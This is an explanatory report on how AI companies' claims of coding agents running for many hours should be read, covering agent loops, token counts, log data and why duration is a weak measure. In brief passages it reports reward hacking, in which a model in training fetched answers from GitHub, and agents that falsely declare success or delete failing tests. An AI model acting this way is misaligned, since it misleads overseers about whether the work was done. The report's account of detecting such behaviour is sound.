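# Multi-Hour Autonomous Coding by AI Models: What the Hours Measure and How to Check Them

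## The claims, and the terms needed to read them

A coding agent is an AI model with software that lets it open files, run programs and read the output, so it can work on a program without a person typing every instruction. Since May 2025, the companies that build these models have reported how long an agent kept going in one stretch. The figures began at seven hours and have since reached days. A claim such as "it worked for 30 hours" can describe several quite different events, and the announcements seldom give enough detail to tell which one happened. Press coverage still tends to treat the figures as a measure of ability.

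The best-known case dates from 29 September 2025, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* says in one sentence that the company had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". Further down, an early customer credits the model with "30+ hours of autonomous coding". The page doesn't name a product, give a line or token count, or describe what people did in the meantime.

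Press reports describe what the model built. For The Verge, Field, in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents*, reported that the model worked by itself for 30 hours on a chat application resembling Slack or Teams and stopped only when it had finished. Field attributes the figure of about 11,000 lines of code to Anthropic. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, says the model worked with "minimal oversight", which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody stepped in. Another account, in TechCrunch's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5, its best AI model for coding*, comes from Anthropic's David Hershey, who had seen the model code for "up to 30 hours" in trials with business customers. In those trials it also set up databases, bought domain names and carried out a SOC 2 audit (a review of security controls).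 An agent needs an account and a means of payment to buy a domain name, so someone must have provided these beforehand.

These accounts don't quite agree. "More than 30 hours" is a minimum and "up to 30 hours" is a maximum, and Anthropic mentioned several tasks while The Verge described a single application. There were probably several long runs, including the one that produced the chat application, but Edwards (2025) pointed out at the time, in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*, that Anthropic gave no specific details of the tasks.

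It is also unclear how much software 11,000 lines is. Over 30 hours, it averages about six lines a minute. Programmers discussed the story under Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone* (2025). One recalled hacking together an office chat program in a few hours. Another thought 11,000 lines was very little for a program with user accounts, invitations and group meetings on five platforms. Several asked where the code was, and one looked for details of its quality but found none.

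### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and writes text. It can't open a file or run a test. A run gets its length from a loop around the model, and each pass has five steps:

1. The model reads the context, meaning everything in front of it at that moment: the instructions, the conversation so far, files, earlier results.
2. It writes either text for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance a command that runs the tests.
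3. Software outside the model runs the tool.
4. That software adds the result to the context.
5. The model reads the longer context, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without asking for a tool, or a rule or a person stops it.

In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, published in June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison describes a small case. He gave the model Claude Fable 5 a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar, asked it in one sentence to look for the cause, and left to do something else in the house. A few minutes later, without further input from him, the model was opening browser windows. One of its tool requests was a command that opened a test page in Safari, waited four seconds, and then ran a short Python script to look for the right window.

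The model reads and writes text as tokens, each often a short word or part of one. Output tokens are those the model writes, including its hidden reasoning wherever the provider counts it, as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT and of the coding agent Codex) did for the usage figures in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025). Input tokens are those the model reads at each pass through the loop, and most of them are earlier conversation sent again. If every pass adds 1,000 tokens, the context holds 200,000 tokens by the 200th pass, but the model has by then read 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 20 million. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in one agent thread, and it would help to know how many of those the model wrote. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a million input tokens cost $8 and a million output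 tokens cost $40.

The context window is the most text a model can process at one step, and a day of tool results will overflow it. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary so that the run can continue. According to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), Codex automatically compacts the session as it nears the limit, repeating this until the task is complete. The model has to choose which details to leave out of the summary before it is clear what the rest of the job will need.

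The scaffold, or harness, is all the software around the model. It offers tools, feeds back results, triggers compaction and controls whether the run continues. An agent is a model and its scaffold working together towards a goal. Announcements usually credit the model with the hours, though Amazon, when it put Claude Fable 5 on sale to its cloud customers in June 2026, wrote more carefully that the model can work for days "in an agent harness like Claude Code", which is Anthropic's own scaffold. The scaffold also partly determines when a run ends. In the comparison that Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* describes, a session ended after five consecutive rounds without a tool call. If the limit had been fifty, some of those runs would have lasted longer with the same model.

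A turn is everything an agent does between one human input and its next stop. Willison's scrollbar hunt was one turn. A session is a series of turns in one conversation or project thread. It may run for a week with a person replying every ten minutes, so a long session is much weaker evidence of autonomy than a long turn. Agents can also end a turn before the work is done, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for developers who have this problem.

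An intervention is any human input after the start that changes, approves, restarts or corrects the run. In September 2025, Codex had three permission levels. In the middle one, the agent could work freely in its own folder but needed a person's approval for anything outside it. Each approval counts as an intervention, so someone who clicked "yes" forty times overnight intervened forty times. A run is unattended only if it had no interventions from start to finish, so a run with "minimal oversight" does not qualify.

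Hidden tests are checks of the finished software that the agent could not see while working. They matter because an agent may engage in reward hacking, which means satisfying a check without doing the work the check was meant to verify. Engineers at the Chinese company Alibaba used its agent model, Qwen3.7-Max, to watch for reward hacking in training runs on software tasks, and flagged 1,618 cases. In some, the model being trained had tried to fetch the correct answers from GitHub, the public code-hosting site.

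### Four kinds of time

Suppose a developer starts an agent at 6 p.m. on Monday and it finishes at midnight on Tuesday night. The wall-clock time, which is the total time from start to finish regardless of what happened in between, is 30 hours.

Active runtime is wall-clock time minus the periods that a stated rule counts as idle, so the figure means little without the rule. At one in the morning, the agent asked for permission to install a package, and it waited until the developer woke at seven. If the rule counts waiting for approval as idle, active runtime is 24 hours. If it also counts the forty minutes when the agent was only waiting for a compiler, active runtime falls to 23 hours and 20 minutes.

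For ten of those 24 hours, the agent delegated parts of the job to three other agents and kept working itself. Summed agent time adds the runtimes of all four, which gives 24 + 3 × 10 = 54 hours. This total can exceed 24 hours in a day, and four agents working in parallel can reach 30 hours in only 7.5.

Human working time is how long a skilled person would need for the same task. It might be 12 hours here, or 120, and nobody can work it out from the other three. Companies sometimes compare it with running time. Alibaba Cloud, for example, writes that its model takes hours to complete projects that typically take a specialised team one to two weeks. Most readers probably take Anthropic's 30 hours to mean unattended wall-clock time for one agent, but Anthropic did not specify this in its announcement.

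### The claims since 2025

The series starts with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* cites the Japanese internet company Rakuten for a refactor (restructuring code without changing what it does) of an open-source project, "running independently for 7 hours". Rakuten's Yusuke Kaji, in a customer quote published by Anthropic, put it at "nearly seven hours", so the announcement seems to have rounded up a little. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that its staff had seen GPT-5-Codex work for more than seven hours at a time in testing. In November it reported more than 24 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in internal evaluations, but The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours* noted that it gave no details of the workloads.

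Alibaba published by far the fullest account in May 2026. Its engineers asked Qwen3.7-Max to speed up an attention kernel, a small program that performs one of the central calculations of a language model. The kernel had to run on a chip from Alibaba's semiconductor arm that was not covered in the model's training. The agent started with a task description, the existing code and an evaluation script. Over about 35 hours, it made 1,158 tool calls, roughly one every two minutes, and tested its kernel 432 times. The final version ran ten times as fast as the reference code on average. How impressive that is depends partly on how well the reference code suited the chip, which Alibaba doesn't discuss. The agent also had the evaluation script in its workspace, so the test was not hidden from it.

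Even here, there is little outside confirmation. The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours* cautions that all the results come from Alibaba itself. The independent tester Artificial Analysis had not yet run the model on its long-task benchmark when *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* was published.

Claims for the newest models are more varied. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) reports that Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, left Claude Fable 5 running overnight and found it still working after eight hours. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language that lets a computer check every step. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and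 Sol* led with a claim of better results from fewer output tokens, and gave no number of hours for that claim.

In the table, "not stated" means that the passage making the claim gives nothing on the point.

| Date and model | Duration | Product | Tokens | Human input | Attempts | Scaffold | Outside check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 7 hours ("nearly seven" in Rakuten's words) | Refactor of an open-source project | Not stated | "Independently"; no detail | Not stated | Not stated | A customer's word | Anthropic |
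| September 2025, GPT-5-Codex | Over 7 hours at a time | Unnamed "large, complex tasks" | Not stated | "Independently"; no detail | Not stated | Not stated; model built for Codex | Not stated | OpenAI |
| September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 30 hours | Unnamed tasks; in the press, a chat application of about 11,000 lines | Not stated | "Minimal oversight" in Nolan | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic, Field |
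| November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Over 24 hours | Unnamed tasks in internal evaluations | "Millions" in a single task, as a general ability | Not stated | Not stated | Codex, with compaction, in the general description | Not stated for the runs | OpenAI |
| May 2026, Qwen3.7-Max | About 35 hours | Attention kernel, 10 times faster than the reference | Not stated; 1,158 tool calls | None after the start, by Alibaba's account | Not stated | Unnamed; one stop rule given | Not stated | Alibaba Cloud |
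| June 2026, Claude Fable 5 | "Days at a time" | None named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Like Claude Code" | Not stated | Amazon |
| July 2026, Claude Fable 5 | 8 hours overnight | None named | Not stated | An instruction to keep going until morning | Not stated | Devin | The user's own judgement | Anthropic |
| November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 30 hours | Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic |
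| November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra | Not stated | None named | "Fewer output tokens"; no total | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |

The attempts column is the most worrying, because a reader of any of these announcements could not tell a 30-hour success on the first try from one that followed nineteen abandoned runs.

### What the dispute is about

Developers cite how long a model can work as a sign of a capability that older models lacked. Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025) says that an agent has to sustain work on a single task for hours, which many earlier models couldn't do. OpenAI calls sustained coherent work "a foundational capability" on the way to more general AI.

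A long run that produces good work suggests a low rate of unrepaired mistakes. Every pass through the loop is another chance to misread a result or forget a constraint, and the mistake then stays in the context for all later passes. If an agent had a 1% chance of a fatal error at each tool call, it would get through Alibaba's 1,158 calls less than once in 100,000 tries (0.99 to the power 1,158). At 0.1%, it would succeed about 31% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors aren't independent and agents repair many of them.

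Sceptics reply that run time alone isn't enough to tell such a run from a loop that somebody left on. Alberti, for example, had told his Fable 5 agent not to stop until he woke up, so the eight hours at least partly reflect how long he slept. The story matters because he also said the agent had been "actually making real progress". The only evidence for that is his word, although he does test these models for a living.

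In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy*, Jason Gorman (2026), who trains software developers, suspects that some people who report days of unattended work are lying. Where he was reasonably sure that nobody had intervened, he found that the agents had not done the work reliably. By his account, they fail at one task, declare success, and carry on while the error spreads into whatever depends on it. He names tricks that hide the failure, such as deleting the failing tests. One way to catch it is mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code to see whether the tests detect them. He cites a C compiler from Anthropic's Claude Code team and a web browser from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, as long experiments whose products didn't work.

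Gorman concludes that nobody has corroborated a case of *reliable* long-run autonomy and that probably nobody ever will with this kind of technology. That prediction looks too strong. A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem leaves much less room for unnoticed errors than a chat application does. But one finished proof doesn't show how often such runs fail, so it doesn't refute his claim about reliability.

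Evaluators object to using hours worked as a measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models and evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, rates models by how long their tasks take skilled people. A model therefore gets the same credit for a three-hour task whether it finishes in 30 hours or twenty minutes. Companies, too, increasingly present shorter times as an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises a higher score on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In physics research, according to Samaa TV's *Claude Fable 5*, one testing partner got nearly the same result from Fable 5 in 36 hours as from GPT-5.5 in four days. Ranking the two by hours worked would put the slower GPT-5.5 ahead. According to a post on Slashpage, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus wrote a vocabulary app of over 10,000 lines in eleven hours. Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 11,000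 lines in 30 hours, but these figures don't show which model did better.

Paying more can also shorten a run. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. If a 30-hour run were spent entirely on generating tokens, fast mode could cut it to 12 hours.

Alberti's account is another reason to be wary of reading the figures as a trend. Alberti, whose team has tried nearly every Claude generation, told Anthropic in 2026 that before Fable an agent could stay on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour". By then Anthropic had reported seven hours for Opus 4 and 30 for Sonnet 4.5. Both accounts may well be honest, because an engineer who wants code worth keeping from an ordinary working day applies a different standard from a company describing what it has seen a model do, perhaps at its best. But both give their figures in hours,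 and the one for Sonnet 4.5 is at least 30 times Alberti's.

So a bare duration leaves a reader with five things to find out:

- What filled the time? The model may have been writing, or waiting for a compiler, a slow server or a person.
- What kept the run going: the model's own next step, or a scaffold that restarted it whenever it stopped?
- Who stepped in, how often, and to do what? Approvals count.
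- Did the later hours improve the result, or had the agent finished everything useful by hour six?
- Does the finished thing work, on checks the agent couldn't see?

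## Where the hours of a long run go

At any moment in a run, an agent working alone is in one of four states. The model is reading its context, the model is writing tokens, a tool is running, or everything has stopped until a person or a server responds. If each pass through the agent loop counts as one step, the time adds up like this:

*Wall-clock time = the sum over all steps of (reading time + output tokens ÷ writing speed + tool time) + time spent waiting for people, rate limits and retries.*

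*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) gives formulas for the first three parts. A model takes φ seconds to produce its first token and then writes ρ tokens a second, so an answer of o tokens takes φ + o/ρ seconds. A tool that takes ℓ seconds per call and runs n times adds ℓ × n seconds. Suppose φ is 3 seconds, and the model writes 210 tokens at 70 a second, then runs a one-minute test suite. The step takes 66 seconds, and the model spends three of them writing.

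Reading time is the delay before the first new token appears. Providers normally keep a cache, a stored copy of the processing already done on the earlier conversation, so the model processes only the newest text in full. A rate limit is a cap on how much one customer can use in a given period, and an agent that reaches it has to wait. A retry repeats something that failed, such as a call that lost its connection. A retry includes its own reading, writing and tool time, but it's useful to count it separately because the failed attempt added nothing.

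The times for each part of a run add up to the elapsed time only when one thing happens at a time. If a tool runs while the model writes, the parts overlap and their sum exceeds the elapsed time, as does the summed time of agents working in parallel.

### What the logs record

Claude Code and Codex save a log of every session by default, with a timestamp on each event and a token count for each call to the model. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) converted such logs into one format and released them without the conversation text. The logs cover 43 developers' use of the two agents between September 2025 and June 2026, and contain 4,265 sessions, 357,161 steps and 432,510 tool calls, with 23 models. The team describes this as its own day-to-day use, mostly for research on computer systems, and warns that other organisations' logs may look different.

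| Part of the time | How to find it in the log |
|---|---|
| Reading | The gap between the latest input (a user message or tool result) and the model's first output. Separate fields count cached and fresh input tokens. |
| Writing | The output-token field divided by writing speed, or the timestamps on the model's output. |
| Tools | An execution time in Codex logs. In Claude Code logs, the gap between a tool call and its result. |
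| People | The gap before the next user message. Approvals fall inside tool time. |
| Rate limits and retries | No event type of their own, so they lengthen other gaps or show up as extra calls. |

Zhu and colleagues calculate speed from these logs by dividing a step's output tokens by the time from its latest input to its last output. The median is 46.8 tokens a second for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex, including the delay before the first token. The Codex logs also include a separate count of hidden reasoning tokens, which let the team estimate a delay of about 3.1 seconds per step and a median writing speed of 61.3 tokens a second after that. Codex also slows down as the context grows, from about 74 tokens a second with 12,000 tokens of context to about 55 with 185,000. The calculations below use a round figure of 70 tokens a second, which is on the fast side, so real writing times are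 probably somewhat longer.

The time between a tool call and its result can overstate how long the tool ran. The log has both times for most Codex tool calls. For those calls, the time until the result came back adds up to 418 hours, and the tools' running time adds up to 341.5 hours. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals, by a person or an automatic check, cause some of the longest gaps between the two. If so, counting all the time between call and result as work by the tool would include those approvals.

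### Thirty hours and 11,000 lines

Press reports of Anthropic's claim for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a run time of 30 hours and an output of about 11,000 lines of code. Thirty hours is 108,000 seconds, so a model that wrote continuously at 70 tokens a second would produce about 7.6 million output tokens.

The finished program needs far fewer tokens. Assuming an average of 11 tokens per line, its 11,000 lines come to 121,000 tokens. Writing them once takes 29 minutes, or 1.6% of the run. Even at 22 tokens per line and the slower TraceLab median for Claude Code, the writing takes 86 minutes, which is less than 5% of 30 hours.

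Some of the remaining 28-plus hours must have gone to reasoning, which doesn't appear in the finished program. In the Codex half of TraceLab, reasoning makes up 36.8 million of 90.1 million output tokens, or 41%. If Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in the same proportion, the 121,000 tokens would grow to about 204,000, and generating them would still take less than an hour. Reasoning could fill the rest of the time only if the model did far more of it than usual.

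It could also have written the program many times over. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models 100 programming-contest problems in four languages and let them see all the tests. They found that output depends less on the length of the final program than on how much the agent reasons and revises. Working in Python, Google's small Gemma model wrote a median of 1,820 tokens up to its first correct solution and another 3,628 after it. The larger GLM-5.2 wrote 758 up to that point and 117 after it. In one case Gemma had a program that passed every test, rewrote it in case it was too slow, and eventually submitted a broken version. But these were ten-minute problems, and a chat application is a different kind of job. To fill 30 hours with writing alone, Sonnet 4.5 would have had to write about 62 tokens for every token in the finished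 program.

Testing probably explains many long runs better. In *Running a Codex Agent for 42h*, a developer describes how a lead agent restructured a desktop application over 42 hours and 17 minutes. Most of that time went into a cycle of changing one part, running all the checks, reviewing the change and fixing any problems. The main phase had 18 such parts, so each took at most a little over two hours on average. The agent could move on only after the code passed several kinds of automatic test, scripts that exercised the live application, and a review by other agents. The 42 hours exclude about a day that the developer spent preparing the specifications with agents. The account has no token figures, so the split between writing and testing is unknown here too.

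Runs also spend time waiting on a person, a rate limit or an overloaded server, and someone could even slow a run down on purpose. Anthropic's two numbers fit a model that wrote almost without a pause, producing 7 million tokens of reasoning and discarded drafts, but they fit equally well a model that wrote 500,000 tokens in two hours, ran tests for eight and sat idle for the other twenty. These would be very different achievements, and the announcement doesn't rule out either.

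### The same sum for 1,300 benchmark runs

Token counts allow a better estimate. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports them for a benchmark of 20 large programming projects. Across 1,300 runs, the agents read 36.3 billion tokens and wrote 192.7 million, so output was about 0.5% of the total. Most of the input was earlier context sent again.

The runs averaged 148,000 output tokens each, which would take 35 minutes to generate at 70 tokens a second. This average is slightly uncertain because the published totals imply 28.1 million tokens a run, while Desai and colleagues give 27.2 million. The two figures may cover slightly different sets of runs. A few very large runs also raise the average. The median run used 7.6 million tokens in all, and the largest used 877.4 million. If output was also 0.5% of the median run, the model wrote for only about ten minutes in that run.

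Desai and colleagues don't publish a table of running times, so the 35 minutes can't be compared directly with how long the runs lasted. The tasks had time limits of two to ten hours, but an agent could finish or give up much earlier. The only run whose duration appears in their appendix, on a Java code-analysis tool, hit its limit after 10,800 seconds, or three hours. If an agent used all its time, 35 minutes of writing would be 29% of a two-hour limit and 6% of a ten-hour one.

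It is also unclear whether the output count includes hidden reasoning. If it doesn't, and reasoning made up 41% of the models' actual output, as it did for Codex in TraceLab, the average rises to about 250,000 tokens, or about an hour of writing. The increase would matter a good deal for a two-hour run and much less for a ten-hour one.

### Where the time goes in everyday use

TraceLab has the timestamps that SWE-Marathon's published totals lack. The answer depends heavily on where one starts and stops the clock:

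| What the clock covers | People | Model | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 92.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Whole sessions, counting no pause as longer than an hour | 64.3% | 14.5% | 21.2% |
| Single requests | None between messages | 41.0% | 59.8% |

(Some rows add up to slightly more than 100%.) A request here is roughly one turn. The average session lasted 8.2 hours, but for 7.6 of those hours the agent was waiting for its user to type. The median session lasted five minutes. A few people evidently left sessions open for days, and those sessions account for most of the idle time. Reporting session length as working time could therefore overstate it by a factor of ten or more.

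Within a request, the tools take somewhat more time than the model, but this balance seems to change with the request's length. At the median, the model takes 28.8 seconds per request and the tools take 0.3 seconds. At the 99th percentile, the model takes 13.6 minutes and the tools take 34.4 minutes. The model and tool percentiles may not come from the same requests, but they suggest that when a request runs very long, a slow tool is usually the reason. The 4% of tool calls that lasted more than a minute took up 85% of all tool time.

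However, the 59.8% probably overstates how long programs were running. In Claude Code, an agent can hand work to a second agent through a tool, and the time the second agent spends writing then counts as tool time for the first. Asking the user a question is also a tool call.

*AgentCgroup* (2026) found a different balance across 144 tasks. The model took 40–45% of the time from start to finish, tools took 13–24%, and starting up the agent and its isolated environment took 31–48%. Excluding start-up, tools took about 20% of the time for an agent using Anthropic's small Haiku model and 35% for one using GLM. Start-up time would hardly matter over 30 hours, but the kind of tool work may carry over. Running tests took 73% of the time that the Haiku agent spent on shell commands, and 45% for the GLM agent.

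Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found the opposite balance in scientific tasks that lasted up to 20 minutes, where running code took most of the time. Their agents had to operate specialised scientific models, and in one task train one, which is slow however quickly the agent writes the command. The researchers therefore limited each run by elapsed time, because a token limit would have restricted how much the agent wrote but not how long its code ran. A coding agent that trains models or compiles a large program is likely to divide its time more like these agents than like those in *AgentCgroup*.

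Compaction and failures also take time. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (2026), an article about a study by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, covers 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. Compaction occurred in 7.8% of sessions and, in those, took a median of 22% of the turn's running time. A tool failed in 9% of turns, and those turns had a median of 36 model calls, four times the usual number. An agent that keeps failing to build its program can therefore run for a long time and write a lot, and someone who sees only the duration could mistake this for hard work.

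Waiting also adds to later reading time. In TraceLab, the cache began to miss after pauses of about five minutes, and after an hour nearly every step had to process its context again. This probably adds only seconds to the run beyond the pause itself.

None of these datasets describes a 30-hour turn. TraceLab's 99th percentile for a single request is 44 minutes. If the model's 41% share of the time in TraceLab held over 30 hours, Sonnet 4.5 would have spent 12.3 hours reading and writing. At the median speed for Claude Code, that is about 2.1 million tokens, roughly 17 times the number needed to write the finished program.

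### Why a token total has to be split

Agents reread so much that a large token total is mostly input. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software issues, four times each, with the same open-source scaffold. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. A closer study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 divided its runs into five phases, from setting up to closing out, and rereading cached text was the largest expense in each. Output tokens cost far more apiece, but there were too few of them to exceed that expense. In TraceLab, cached input also made up the largest share of the estimated cost, at 59.5%, followed by fresh input at 29.2% and output at 11.2%.

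Using more tokens doesn't mean more progress either. Bai and colleagues found that, of four runs on the same issue, the run with the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run with the fewest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Success rates rose a little from the lowest-token run to the next and then levelled off. The high-token runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Token use also didn't follow the difficulty of the issue very closely. Of the issues that experts thought would take a person under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour.

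Comparing totals also requires knowing what each provider counts. In Claude Code's logs, the `input_tokens` field leaves out text read from the cache, whereas Codex's input total includes it. Strands Agents' *Usage*, a documentation page for agent developers, suggests checking whether input plus output equals the total for a single call. If it does, the input figure already includes cached text, and adding the cache fields would count it twice. Reasoning tokens can also be double-counted. According to ccusage, a program that summarises coding agents' logs, Codex's output figure already includes them, though the log also lists them separately. As *measuring tokens* points out, a provider can add its own instructions and policy text, which may be impossible to count from outside.

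*Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes OpenAI's best-documented long run. Choi gave GPT-5.3-Codex an empty project folder and full access, set the reasoning level to "Extra High" and asked it to build a design tool. The agent worked from a specification Choi had written and from files containing a plan with milestones, instructions for carrying it out and a running record of decisions. It ran for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code, running tests and other checks after each milestone. Choi calls the result real and testable but not ready for production. The article's text doesn't break down the token count into fresh input, cached input and output.

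Writing 13 million tokens in 25 hours would take 144 tokens a second without pausing. At 61.3 tokens a second, TraceLab's median for Codex, one agent could write at most 5.5 million in that time, so most of the 13 million must be input. Writing 30,000 lines at 11 tokens each takes at least 330,000 output tokens, or 79 minutes at 70 tokens a second. The true output could therefore be anywhere between 330,000 and 5.5 million tokens, and writing it could have taken anywhere from 79 minutes to the full 25 hours.

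The 13 million tokens probably don't include cached input. A typical Codex step in TraceLab rereads about 116,000 cached tokens. If the total included those, it would cover only about 112 steps, so the agent would have had to average one step every 13 minutes and write about 270 lines per step.

A second Codex run makes a useful comparison, because its owner published every type of token. In *What I Learned After Burning 3.3B Tokens on a Long Refactor*, a developer reports on a session with GPT-5.5 that spanned 89 hours:

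| Type of token | Amount | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 3.26 billion | about $1,632 |
| Fresh input | 43.2 million | about $216 |
| Output, including reasoning | 4.26 million | about $128 |

The costs use the list prices that Zhu and colleagues give for GPT-5.5, and they add up to the developer's own estimate of $1,975.55. Without the cached input, this session used about 535,000 tokens an hour. Choi's figure was 520,000. The match may be a coincidence, since the models and tasks were different, but it would also make sense if Choi's figure left out cached input. If the proportions were also similar, Choi's agent wrote roughly 1.2 million tokens, which would take between four and five hours at 70 tokens a second, and the total with cached input was around 900 million. An accurate report of the same 25 hours might therefore give 1.2 million tokens if it counted only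 output, 13 million if it counted everything except cached input, or 900 million if it counted everything.

### How far "long token generation" describes these runs

By a rough estimate, the model spent only about a fifth of the 89-hour refactor writing text. At TraceLab's median speed for Codex, writing 4.26 million tokens would take about 19 hours. The session also had about 22,000 model calls, and a delay of 3.1 seconds before each would add another 19 hours. The total of 38 hours is 43% of the span, close to the 41% that the model took in ordinary requests. The developer doesn't separate tool time from idle time, so the split of the other 51 hours is unknown.

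This suggests that the number of steps matters about as much as the amount of text. An agent that takes thousands of small steps waits through the starting delay every time. Many of the steps in this session did very little. Of the 25,383 tool calls, 8,441 used a Codex tool that sends input to a running program, and agents often call this tool just to wait for a command to finish. The developer also noticed the same status checks and searches repeated throughout.

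Alibaba's 35-hour kernel run made 1,158 tool calls, or one step every 109 seconds if each step made one call. At 70 tokens a second, Qwen3.7-Max would have had to write an average of about 7,600 tokens per step to fill that time. In TraceLab, 99% of Claude Code steps produced fewer than 6,600 tokens, and 99% of Codex steps produced fewer than 3,600. Qwen may well reason at greater length than those models, particularly on a problem this technical. But the agent also ran 432 kernel tests, which probably took up much of the 35 hours.

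"Long token generation" therefore describes perhaps two-fifths of a typical long run if we count the delay before each reply, and considerably less if we count only the writing. It describes the product poorly, because the final code is only a small part of what the model writes. The phrase could fit a run with long reasoning and little tool use much better, and Anthropic's 30-hour run with Sonnet 4.5 may have been one.

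## Why running time alone is easy to stretch

Agents can take very different amounts of time to do the same job with similar results. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a post on the forum LessWrong by researchers from MATS, an AI safety training programme, reports how long two agents took on the same set of programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, averaged 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5, running in Codex, averaged 17.5 minutes.

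### The same tasks in 85 minutes and in 17.5

The tasks came from ProgramBench, a set of 200 in which the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write its own version from scratch. It can run the original to see how it behaves, but it has no internet access, and hidden tests score the result. The prompt told the agent to begin its output with an honest guess, in whole minutes, of how long the job would take. The post doesn't give the number of runs behind these averages:

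| | Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 99 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Average running time | 85 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Shortest and longest run | 10 and 177 minutes | 5 and 38 minutes |
| Estimates within a factor of 1.5 of the real time | 64% | 1% |
| Average share of hidden tests passed | 65.1% | 60.5% |

Opus's guesses of its running time were much closer than GPT-5.5's, but mostly by luck. Both models guessed around an hour and a half for most tasks, and Opus happened to take about that long. On the runs that Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its guesses were as far off as GPT-5.5's.

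Writing speed explains little of the gap. The researchers cite 62 and 81 tokens a second for the two models, which could account for a factor of 1.3, while the running times differ by a factor of 4.9. Slow tools don't explain it either, because thinking and writing took more than 80% of the time. The post attributes the difference to the scaffold and the effort, saying that Claude Code continues until the model judges the task solved, while Codex often stops at a certain time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), the full paper that grew out of this work, more cautiously attributes the times to each model and scaffold together. The researchers later ran Claude Fable 5.1 in both scaffolds, and it took a median of 1.7 times as long in Codex, the opposite of what one would expect from the post's explanation. Those Codex runs also went through a different provider, so the scaffold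 may not be the whole reason.

Opus 4.8 ran nearly five times as long and passed 4.6 percentage points more of the tests. Without the number of runs, it's hard to tell whether that difference is real. In a second round, Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after about 30 minutes and scored 82.0%. The longer runs in that round produced clearly better programs. The gap in running time was a little over an hour in both rounds, but the gap in quality was about three times as large in the second, so a reader couldn't tell from the running times alone which round had the larger gap in quality.

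### Ways to lengthen a run, and their traces in the log

A model takes longer to write the same code on slower hardware. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code that take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a provider's network connection and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. A job with six hours of writing on the data-centre chip would therefore take 30 hours on the consumer card. The log would show the same number of output tokens but longer model calls. Paying for faster output shortens the running time. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation, this option doesn't change the model's capability, and a field in each response records whether it ran at "fast" or "standard" speed.

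A queue or a rate limit adds time in which the model does nothing. When a customer exceeds the limit for fast mode, the server returns an error with a waiting time, and Anthropic's software by default waits and retries up to twice. In one experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1 to work for ten minutes, but the run lost its connection and Codex kept retrying until a time limit ended the run at 80 minutes. The ordinary session logs don't label such waits. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, Claude Code can export a more detailed trace that marks every retry and separates the time a tool spent waiting for permission from the time it ran. The user has to switch this trace on before the run.

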